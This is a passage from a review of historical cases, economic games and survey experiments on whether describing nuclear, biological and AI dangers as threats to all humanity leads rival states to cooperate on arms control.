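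Baruch's plan, one of these proposals, drew on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee thought that inspecting national nuclear plants would not be enough, because a country could divert material from a peaceful plant to a bomb. It wanted an international authority to control uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Inspectors could then treat any national plant of this kind as a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment and that no Security Council member should be able to veto it.

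Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss control afterwards. The United States insisted on keeping its bombs until a control system was working. Each proposal made the other side take the greater risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while America still had bombs. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, only America would have known how to build more. Gromyko's plan would have required America to give up its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

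The dispute over the veto had a similar basis. Most UN members in 1946 sided with Washington, so Soviet leaders could expect to lose any vote on whether they had cheated. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

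Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. These explanations are compatible, and all of them would have applied even if every negotiator had been terrified of the bomb. The political scientist Rabitz's theory that uncertainty and unequal capacity prevent early agreement on regulating technology also fits a negotiation between a state that had the bomb and one that didn't.

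The leaders were probably not frightened enough for this case to be a clean test of whether believing in a shared threat leads states to cooperate. According to *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, President Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb threatened everyone, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before the warning reached him. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Still, the United States offered to give up the bomb on conditions while it was the only country that had it, and it might not have done so without the shock of Hiroshima. The case therefore gives some support to the idea that fear leads states to start negotiating,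 but very little to the idea that it leads them to reach an agreement.

### What the nuclear powers later agreed

Although the plan for international control failed, governments slowly agreed on smaller measures. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) lists bans on nuclear tests and on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, followed by the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. States gave up little by accepting the bans on particular places, because none had come to depend on nuclear weapons there.

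The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is good evidence that fear can help states cooperate. It badly frightened leaders in both Washington and Moscow, and each side knew the other had been frightened too. Within ten months they had set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to verify, because they could not agree on inspections.

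The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went further. By then, Boudreaux and colleagues argue, each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The treaty let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them if they promised to negotiate disarmament. Other members agreed not to build their own and accepted international inspectors, and in return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology. These terms suited the most powerful parties, and presenting the treaty as a matter of national security was enough to justify it in both Washington and Moscow. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

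Belfield suggests adding the limits on anti-ballistic missiles to Sears's list of successes. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict defences against incoming missiles, because a state that felt safe behind them might be more willing to strike first. Each accepted being vulnerable for the sake of its own security, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 when it thought the limits no longer served that purpose.

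### The ban on biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He warned that they could cause global epidemics and said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". Three years later governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. In its preamble, the parties say they are acting "for the sake of all mankind". This appears to be a very good case for shared-threat framing, because rival superpowers formally agreed to abolish a whole class of weapon.

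But Nixon's advisers also had narrower reasons for giving up biological weapons. The weapons' effects depended on the weather and were hard to control, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But poorer countries might find biological weapons a cheap substitute for a nuclear arsenal, so the United States had an interest in discouraging everyone from developing them. It began to dismantle its programme before there was a treaty, regardless of what the Soviet Union did. In terms of the two-state example, restraint was its best choice even if its rival raced.

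The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN secretary-general investigate complaints, but the United States and the Soviet Union left this power out of the text they presented in 1971. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. The American government could accept such weak terms because it did not expect to lose much if others cheated.

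The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. Soon after signing the convention, it set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which helped to turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Belfield asks whether the convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the only one whose destructive capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons.

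Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after touring their former weapons sites in December 1991. If his colleagues shared his belief, inspections might have removed one reason for the Soviet programme, though Soviet leaders had others. The parties spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the system would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research.

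The convention had some effect. No government now openly claims a right to possess biological weapons, and American inspectors or defectors who found a programme could at least show that it was illegal. But states could tolerate Soviet cheating in 1972 only because they did not expect biological weapons to decide a war. Governments that expect AI to decide a war are unlikely to accept a promise on the same terms.

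### Nuclear winter and the end of the Cold War

In late 1983 a group of American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations of how a nuclear war would affect the climate. Smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, and temperatures in continental interiors could fall far below freezing even in summer. Crops would fail in countries that no bomb had hit. Soviet scientists ran their own model and reached similar conclusions.

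Before the nuclear winter calculations, a state could hope to survive a nuclear war by destroying its rival's missiles in a surprise attack. If the calculations were right, such an attack might starve the attacker's own people even without retaliation, so even a purely selfish leader had a reason for restraint, whatever the rival intended. Hinton makes a similar argument about AI when he says that a system could escape control in whichever country built it.

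Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both spoke as if the idea of nuclear winter had affected them. In February 1985 Reagan told *The New York Times* that a nuclear war might "wipe out the earth as we know it", and compared nuclear winter to the cold summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the 1800s. In 2000 Gorbachev said that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. In Geneva in November 1985 they stated together that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles, and by 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692. The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000.

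The order of events weakens the case that warnings of nuclear winter made the United States more willing to cooperate. Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won, more than a year before Sagan and his colleagues published their work on nuclear winter. He proposed a shield against missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in March 1983. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter made deterrence and missile defence more important, so American officials used the new danger to support a policy they already had.

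Gorbachev had other reasons to want agreements. Military spending was a heavy burden on a weak economy, he feared an expensive race in missile defences, and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had shown him what radiation from a single reactor could do. He agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846, but this removed American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. He also made his remark about nuclear winter more than a decade later, when he was explaining his decisions to the public.

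The cuts were also far smaller than those needed to rule out a nuclear winter by Sagan's estimate. He estimated that one might become possible somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, so avoiding it would have required the two governments to reduce their arsenals by well over 90 percent. The 1987 treaty covered less than 5 percent of their warheads, and the next one, in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. Both treaties came after the scientific warning had become less certain. By 1986 some climate scientists thought the effects would be much milder than Sagan had calculated, though more recent models have again produced severe and lasting cold. Nuclear winter probably strengthened two leaders' existing horror of nuclear war, but economic pressure, a new Soviet leadership and acceptable inspections explain more of what they signed.

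### Why the bomb is still here

Governments kept thousands of nuclear weapons after the Cold War, even though few of them deny that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* attributes this partly to timing. When nuclear weapons were new, leaders disagreed about whether they endangered humanity. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had built armies, alliances and doctrines around the bomb, which made it hard to abolish. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it.

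The article also blames the way nuclear deterrence distributes its benefits and risks. Many people believe that deterrence makes major wars rarer but would lead to far greater destruction if it failed. If it had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, for example, the chance of failure would be about 4 percent over a president's four-year term and about 63 percent over a century. Today's citizens and leaders receive most of the benefit, while later generations, other countries and other species bear most of the expected harm. Each generation can therefore reasonably decide, out of self-interest, to keep the bomb, even though deterrence is likely to fail eventually if they all do so.

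Surveys from the Cold War and more recent years provide some evidence that people can believe in a danger without treating it as a priority. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most did not name it as one of their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues concluded in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a distant worry that they could do nothing about. These people already believed in the danger, so a more vivid description of it would not have convinced them that it was urgent or that they could help prevent it.

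Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer a more philosophical explanation. Sovereign states act as though they will last indefinitely, but a warning of human extinction implies that they may not. Taking such a warning seriously seems to require an authority above the state, like the one proposed in the Baruch Plan. Leaders avoid this conclusion by "eternalizing" the danger, or treating it as something humanity can live with for ever. They find this habit in the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. In an earlier paper, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) argued that eternalizing the nuclear danger also makes nuclear war more likely, because it hides how serious the danger is.

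This theory is hard to distinguish from a simpler one, in which leaders call a danger manageable because the alternative would require giving up a lot. Ozone depletion is also a problem for the theory, since governments accepted a warning about a planetary danger without giving up much sovereignty. Perhaps the warning matters less than what states would lose by adopting the remedy. Uchaev and Kvartalnov count no successes over nuclear weapons, whereas Sears counts two, mainly because they ask whether states removed the danger and he counts reducing it as a success.

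Both explanations suggest that limits on AI would be easier to agree on before governments and companies depend on the most dangerous systems, but that leaders will be least convinced of the danger then. The 2026 article qualifies the comparison, because AI might be a danger that people solve once rather than one they live with indefinitely. But it notes that competing companies could face the same temptation with each new system if it brings large profits and only a small additional chance of disaster.

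### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI could soon automate AI research and lead quickly to superintelligence. He called superintelligence "a matter of national security", said that the United States must win, and expected the government to take over development in a secure programme, "the Project".

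One critic used Sears's thesis to argue that Aschenbrenner's essay was dangerous. Aschenbrenner mentioned national security 31 times and humanity six times, and he presented China, rather than AI itself, as the main threat. The critic argued that persuading officials that a race is inevitable helps to start one. The critic pointed out that the Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany would not get the bomb, and that Americans later worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Scientists who wanted international control lost influence once the security establishment took charge. If AI followed the same path, the critic argued, a temporary lead would not leave time for safety work, because officials would always see a rival close behind.

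The critic also thought that an agreement on superintelligence might be easier to reach than one on the Baruch Plan, because nobody has superintelligence yet. Neither side would have to disarm first, and neither can be sure of winning the race to build it. The treaties on Antarctica, orbit and the seabed give this some support, since states find it easier to renounce what they have not built. But states had little reason to put bombs in Antarctica, while they have strong commercial and military reasons to build more capable AI.

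One problem raised in the replies is that the argument from Sears relies on a definition of macrosecuritization failure that includes the failure to reduce the danger, so it is true by definition that such failure leaves people in danger. The critic accepted that the point was badly worded and called the definition "quite slippery", but maintained that there was still an empirical claim, that states do too little when national-security framing wins. Testing this would require judging the framing and the outcome separately. Nixon's decision on biological weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty count against a strict version of the claim, because states restrained themselves for national-security reasons. The Soviet biological programme and the failure of the Baruch Plan support it.

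Another reply was that political opposition to AI regulation seemed so strong that national-security officials might be the only people able to persuade a Republican government to act, even if involving them made a Manhattan-style project more likely. The critic answered that Republicans also care about other things, and that a strategy with a poor record does not become wise because the alternative looks unlikely. Another respondent, partly won over by the critic, pointed out that Aschenbrenner himself thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling superintelligence within months if America had a lead of a year or two. On that view, a faster programme was also safer. Whether he is right is a technical question that framing the danger differently cannot answer.

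Some writers have since used national-security framing to argue against an unrestricted AI race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that states compete to preserve their relative power. It proposes that each state deter rivals from trying to dominate the world with AI by being ready to sabotage any attempt, and calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, partly because a state falling behind might feel justified in attacking before the leader finished. In a general discussion of nuclear weapons, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that protecting the nation and protecting humanity are different aims, but that a state that neglects humanity's survival also endangers its own.

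These works suggest that protecting the nation and protecting humanity conflict less than Sears implied. A government will accept limits to protect itself if it thinks that racing makes it less safe. However, sabotage and pre-emptive attack are a poor basis for trust, and a state that holds back only because it fears its rival has good reason to resume racing once it is less afraid.

### Who speaks for humanity

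Shared-threat framing can also serve one state's interests. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's work, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that it could legitimise "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". A small group of officials and experts from powerful countries would probably decide what threatens humanity and which emergency measures will protect it. Hobson and Corry note that people have often excluded others from "humanity" or "civilisation", and that liberal states have justified wars as ways of protecting human life. They also object to treating distant risks as immediate threats. An emergency measure might end a specific threat, but risks are everywhere, so an emergency declared against them could be permanent. Their most extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy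 civilisation.

Hobson and Corry rely on general history rather than on cases in which this suspicion blocked an agreement. The Baruch Plan is a plausible case. Soviet leaders heard an appeal on behalf of mankind from the only state with the bomb, and saw the plan as a way to preserve that monopoly. Baruch may have been sincere, but that could not have reassured them while the terms favoured the United States. An American proposal to freeze AI development at current levels would meet the same suspicion in Beijing.

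Sears shared some of this concern. In a conversation that Belfield recalls, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work left out differences between people to speak of humanity as a whole. He concluded that calling something a global priority requires a truly global discussion. Such a discussion would make the description fairer, but it would also involve more governments, each with its own view of which dangers come first.

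Officials can also describe AI as dangerous without declaring an emergency. In the American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied, some writers named adversaries and justified extraordinary measures, while others described risks and recommended preventing them through ordinary regulation. The second approach gives governments less reason to seize new powers, but also less reason to make the large sacrifices that campaigners want.

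## Laboratory games in which a group can lose everything

The best-known evidence that a common problem unites rival groups comes from a 1954 summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues set groups of eleven- and twelve-year-old boys against each other, then tried to reconcile them. Sherif's team could create the common problem themselves and watch what the boys did, whereas nobody in the ozone and climate talks could choose when the danger appeared or how it affected each side.

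### Robbers Cave

The boys did not know one another beforehand. The staff divided them into two groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, and let each group settle in separately. The staff then held a tournament with prizes that only one group could win. Soon the groups were raiding each other's cabins and saying they wanted nothing more to do with the other side. Bringing them together for pleasant activities did not help. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes a shared lunch that turned into a fight with bread rolls and mashed potato.

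The staff then cut off the camp's drinking water by closing a valve at the tank and covering it with boulders. They also stuffed sacking into the tap and announced that they needed about 25 people to find the fault. Thirsty boys from both groups took turns clearing the tap for most of an hour and celebrated together when the water ran. At supper that evening, the two groups were throwing food at each other again.

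More shared problems followed. The boys wanted to see a film that neither group could afford alone, and agreed that each group would pay $3.50. There were fewer Eagles, so each of them paid 39 cents and each Rattler 31, but both sides thought this fair. Later, the truck due to fetch their lunch would not start, and they pulled it with their tug-of-war rope. *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, by Sherif, reports that by the end, the share of named friends who came from the opposing side had risen from almost none to 23 percent in one group and had reached 36 percent in the other. The share of extremely hostile ratings, such as "all of them are stinkers", fell from 21 to 1.5 percent in one group and from 36.5 to 6 percent in the other.

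Sherif called these problems superordinate goals, meaning goals that both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. He distinguished them from a common enemy, which he had used to unite boys at a camp in 1949 but rejected in 1954 because uniting two groups against a third widens the conflict. However, the staff told the boys in the 1954 study that vandals had sometimes tampered with the water system, so the study did not completely exclude a common enemy.

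Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, reports that the staff also adjusted scores to increase the rivalry and let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the Eagles would go home if they lost. At an earlier camp in 1953, which failed, a counsellor called one team "soft" for congratulating the losers, and some of the staff pulled down a tent in the hope that one group would blame the other. Perry cites the psychologist Michael Billig, who pointed out that the experimenters were a third group in the experiments. This criticism mainly weakens the claim that competition alone made the boys hostile. But the reconciliation also depended on adults who controlled the camp and could keep supplying new problems until the boys got along, and no one has that kind of power over the United States and China.

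Controlling AI would be a superordinate goal if neither country could make itself safe alone. But a state that considers giving up a dangerous AI programme has not yet suffered the harm, can't easily see whether its rival has stopped, and may profit by carrying on. The boys, by contrast, were already thirsty, could see that the taps were dry and could watch each other work, and neither group could gain by leaving the tap blocked.

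### The collective-risk game

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues designed a game that includes the temptation missing from Robbers Cave. Six students each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player secretly puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and then everyone sees what the others gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, they may all lose everything they have left. The probability of this loss is 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game, and the researchers tell the players which it is at the start.

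If everyone gives €2 a round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps €40 unless the disaster happens. With a 90 percent risk, giving nothing leaves each player with €4 on average, so giving is much better. With a 50 percent risk it leaves €20, the same as giving, and with a 10 percent risk it leaves €36.

Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target at 90 percent, one at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. This supports the weaker version of the claim about AI, since players who faced a greater danger cooperated more. The five failures at 90 percent count against the strong version, although most of those groups came close. Every player knew how large the danger was, knew that the others knew, and could follow their contributions round by round, and paying was clearly in everyone's interest.

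Groups could fail because, with a 90 percent risk, this is roughly an assurance game. If the other five players give €20 each, the sixth keeps €20 by doing the same and €4 on average by giving nothing. But if the others are not going to reach the target, any contribution is wasted. Players may also give a little less than their fair share, hoping others will make up the difference, and the group fails if several do this.

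Whether a joint effort is worthwhile in this game depends on both the size of the danger and how much players must give up. Players who care only about their average winnings do better with a joint effort than with none if the fraction of their money they give up is smaller than the probability of losing everything. At Hinton's odds of 10 to 20 percent, giving up 5 percent of one's money would be worthwhile in this game, but giving up half would not. Two leaders who both accepted his estimate could therefore disagree about a treaty because they disagreed about how much they would have to give up.

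In another experiment by Milinski's team, players cooperated less when they had to wait weeks for the benefit, and even less when it went to future generations, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*. Limits on AI might have the same problem, because companies would lose profits now to prevent a harm that might come years later.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

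Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. In 2012 Astrid Dannenberg and Barrett, the economist whose treaty model was discussed earlier, tested two kinds of uncertainty. Players who did not know exactly how much they would lose in a catastrophe cooperated about as well as before, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much they had to contribute to prevent it.

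In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then measured how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every contributed chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay in a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely. Before contributing, the students announced how much they intended to give, but these pledges were not binding.

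| Threshold (chips) | Groups that gave enough to be sure of avoiding catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Their theory predicts the sharp drop between the second and third rows. Suppose a group is on course to reach the top of its range, where it would be safe, and one player considers holding back a single €1 chip. The player would save €0.95, after allowing for the lost €0.05. If the range is 10 chips wide, holding back one chip adds a 10 percent chance of losing €15, an average loss of €1.50, so the player contributes it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the added risk is only 5 percent and the average loss is €0.75, so the player keeps the chip. Everyone else can reason the same way, and the group falls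 short. A player gains on average by holding back a chip when the range is wider than the loss from catastrophe divided by the net saving on a chip, which is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

The players are in an assurance game on one side of that line and a prisoner's dilemma on the other, although the catastrophe is equally bad on both. Promises were also non-binding in every group, but students mostly kept them only where doing so was in their own interest.

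This is bad news for an agreement on AI, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people could lose control of it. A developer can always reason that one more training run probably won't cross the threshold. But the formula also gives some support to people who stress how terrible the outcome would be. When the loss is larger, contributing makes sense under more uncertainty about the threshold. If the catastrophe had cost each student €95 instead of €15, contributing would have made sense even with a range of 100 to 200. In these games, uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be has little effect, but how bad players expect it to be can matter a great deal. If leaders thought that losing control meant extinction, and cared about that as much as the warnings imply they should, they might hold back even without knowing where the threshold was.

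In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated the comparison in Australia with 240 people playing a version of Milinski's game. Players whose group missed the threshold lost 90 percent of their remaining money. When players knew that the threshold was $120, nine groups in ten reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only three in ten contributed at least $120. The groups facing uncertainty still gave $101 on average, compared with $119 in the other groups.

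The researchers also tested whether a warning halfway through the game would help groups cooperate. Telling players that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 had little effect, and four of ten groups reached $120. When the range was $108 to $132, seven of ten did, though with so few groups the improvement over the baseline of three could be due to chance. Only two of those ten groups reached $132, the total that guaranteed safety, which would have cost each player $22. This suggests that a general warning that danger from AI is near would do less than evidence about which systems are dangerous, and that even good evidence might arrive too late for some groups to act on it.

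Hurlstone and his co-authors also cite earlier games in which players contributed more when there was an uncertain threshold than when there was none. They infer that speaking of avoiding "dangerous" change rather than gradual change has helped climate negotiators. This is one of the few places where this research bears directly on framing, but the inference is weak. The players faced a real threshold and had good reason to believe in it, while a negotiator who hears the word "dangerous" may not have such a reason.

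Even when the range was widest, players in these experiments had more information than governments have about AI, because the players knew that every value in the range was equally likely. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some studies in which groups do worse without that knowledge and others that find no significant difference.

### Unequal players and the value of talking

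Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added inequality between players to Milinski's game. A computer made everyone's first three contributions. In some groups it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" players began making their own choices with €28 and the "rich" with €40. In other groups it took €6 from everyone. The chance of disaster was 50 percent. In half the groups of each kind, players could also announce how much they meant to give, without being held to it.

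Without announcements, five of ten equal groups reached the target but only two of ten unequal ones did. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal ones reached it. With so few groups, the improvement from two to six could be chance, but the players' contributions help to explain it. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich gave €3.17 on average in their first free round, compared with €2.06 in those that failed. By the end, the rich and poor members of successful groups had contributed about the same in total. In failing groups, the poor had contributed €18.17 each and the rich €12.83.

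Players also disagreed about what was fair. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich ones agreed that the rich should have contributed more. Both groups faced the same danger and understood it, so a stronger warning would not have settled the disagreement. An early sacrifice by the rich players seems to have been more useful. States that lead in AI could do something similar, for instance by accepting a limit before asking others to accept one.

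*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes another experiment, in which players did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. Cooperative players kept contributing even after the group had fallen behind, but committed free riders paid no attention. The paper concludes that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by trying to persuade sceptics. This strategy would be reasonable for AI if the willing states could reduce the danger by themselves, but not if a free rider was a key actor.

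### How an AI race differs

Students playing for small sums may not behave like heads of government. In one recent version of the game, in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), players' choices affect a bonus of at most $2.50. Other studies, such as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), use language models as players, but this doesn't make the games more representative of treaty negotiators. Milinski accepts that real climate talks are far more complex, but according to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, he still thinks the game represents the basic interaction correctly.

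The basic interaction may be different for AI, because a state that races alone in the two-state example gains a lead it can use against its rival, while a player who gives nothing in Milinski's game keeps some money but gains no power over the others. The game could be changed so that a player who held back while the other five paid their share also won a prize if the disaster did not happen. At a 90 percent risk, the prize would have to be worth more than €160, four times the player's original money, to make holding back worthwhile. At a 50 percent risk, any prize would be enough. Rivalry therefore harms cooperation most when the danger is serious but not overwhelming, which is how many people who worry about AI describe it.

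Contributions in these games also add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one, but careful states could not make up for a single developer reckless enough to cause a catastrophe. The players see what everyone has contributed, either after each round or at the end, and nobody can fake a contribution. Because verification is in effect perfect, the groups' failures are more worrying and their successes are harder to apply to AI.

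Finally, the researchers set the danger through the payoffs, and the players know that any loss will fall on all of them. A player who reads that there is a 90 percent chance of losing everything has no reason to suspect a rival of exaggerating, or to hope that only the rival will suffer. Like the formal models, the games therefore show how people behave once they accept that they share a danger, but they don't test whether calling AI a threat to all humanity would lead anyone to accept that.

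### Crisis exercises with officials

Some researchers have put officials and other experts through imaginary AI crises, so the players are much closer to the people who would make the real decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks.

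The research institute RAND has run a longer series in the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". A later report in the same series, also called *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic. The participants play the president's top security advisers and recommend what the United States should do.

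These exercises were meant to help governments prepare for a crisis, but they are a poor test of whether rivals would cooperate in one. Everyone plays for the same government, so there is no rival team to accept or refuse an offer. RAND also designs each scenario as an acute crisis for American national or economic security, so participants start with a national-security framing. A better test would put an American and a Chinese team in separate rooms and vary only how their briefings described the danger.

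*Responding to the Unknown*, a scenario from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, suggests that a shared danger might be hard to recognise during a real crisis. Participants receive ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory may have lost control of a system, and then see signs of foreign interference. An official could read the same evidence as a sign that AI threatens everyone or that a rival is attacking, and might have to choose before anyone knew which was right.

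## Survey experiments on how AI risk is described

Survey experiments assign participants texts at random, so a clear difference between the answers of large groups must come from what they read. An ordinary poll may find that people who fear AI want different policies from people who don't, but it can't show that fear is the reason, because the two groups probably also differ in age, politics and much else.

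### Three texts about an arms race

The most direct test is an experiment on American adults in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT, which Zhang and Dafoe (2019) describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000 of them, chosen to match the adult population by age, gender, race and education (*Appendix A*).

All participants read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons, propaganda and other purposes. A control group of 510 people read nothing else. Another 505 read a nationalist text in which military and technology leaders urged the government to invest much more and stay ahead of China.

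A third group, of 493, read that racing could lead both countries to deploy military AI they did not fully understand or control, causing catastrophic accidents. This war-risk text ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The last 492 people read a "common humanity" text. It had the same paragraph about accidents but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization" and his hope that researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

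All participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table shows the share who agreed somewhat or strongly with each statement, based on the answers in *Appendix B*.

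| Text | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

Zhang and Dafoe found only one clear effect. The war-risk text lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent, which matches the fall in the average score from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points. Because the experiment allowed six comparisons with the control group, a single modest effect may be partly luck.

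None of the texts clearly changed support for cooperation with China, the result that matters most for the claim about AI. The war-risk and common-humanity texts differ only in the closing quotation, which makes them especially useful to compare. People who read Musk's warning about the race became less keen on military investment, while those who read Hawking's words about civilisation were about as keen as people who had read nothing. Presenting the danger as one to all humanity therefore seems to have added nothing, but blaming the race may have had some effect. The comparison is imperfect because readers may trust the two men differently and Hawking's quotation was partly hopeful.

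The nationalist text had no clear effect either. The control group had also read about an arms race with China, so people may have learned little new from the extra text.

Many people also saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. The correlation between wanting to cooperate with China and wanting more military AI was only −0.05, so one answer barely predicted the other. Zhang and Dafoe report that 29 percent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured military investment, which is lower than one would expect from so weak a correlation. The correlation was strongest, at −0.12, among readers of the war-risk text (*Appendix C*). Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain the trade-off, because people don't see it for themselves.

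The result is now eight years old, and the participants had little experience of capable AI. They also read about a war caused by badly understood military systems, which is not quite the danger Hinton describes. Repeating the experiment today with a text about AI escaping human control might give a different result.

### Does a warning worry people, and do they act?

More recent experiments confirm that warnings can raise concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation,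 and others about AI's benefits.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, as some critics say. They found that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms, which was much greater to begin with. This is good evidence that describing AI as a threat to humanity can change what the public believes. But the finding is only about concern, and Zhang and Dafoe's experiment suggests that a worrying text does not necessarily make people more willing to cooperate with a rival.

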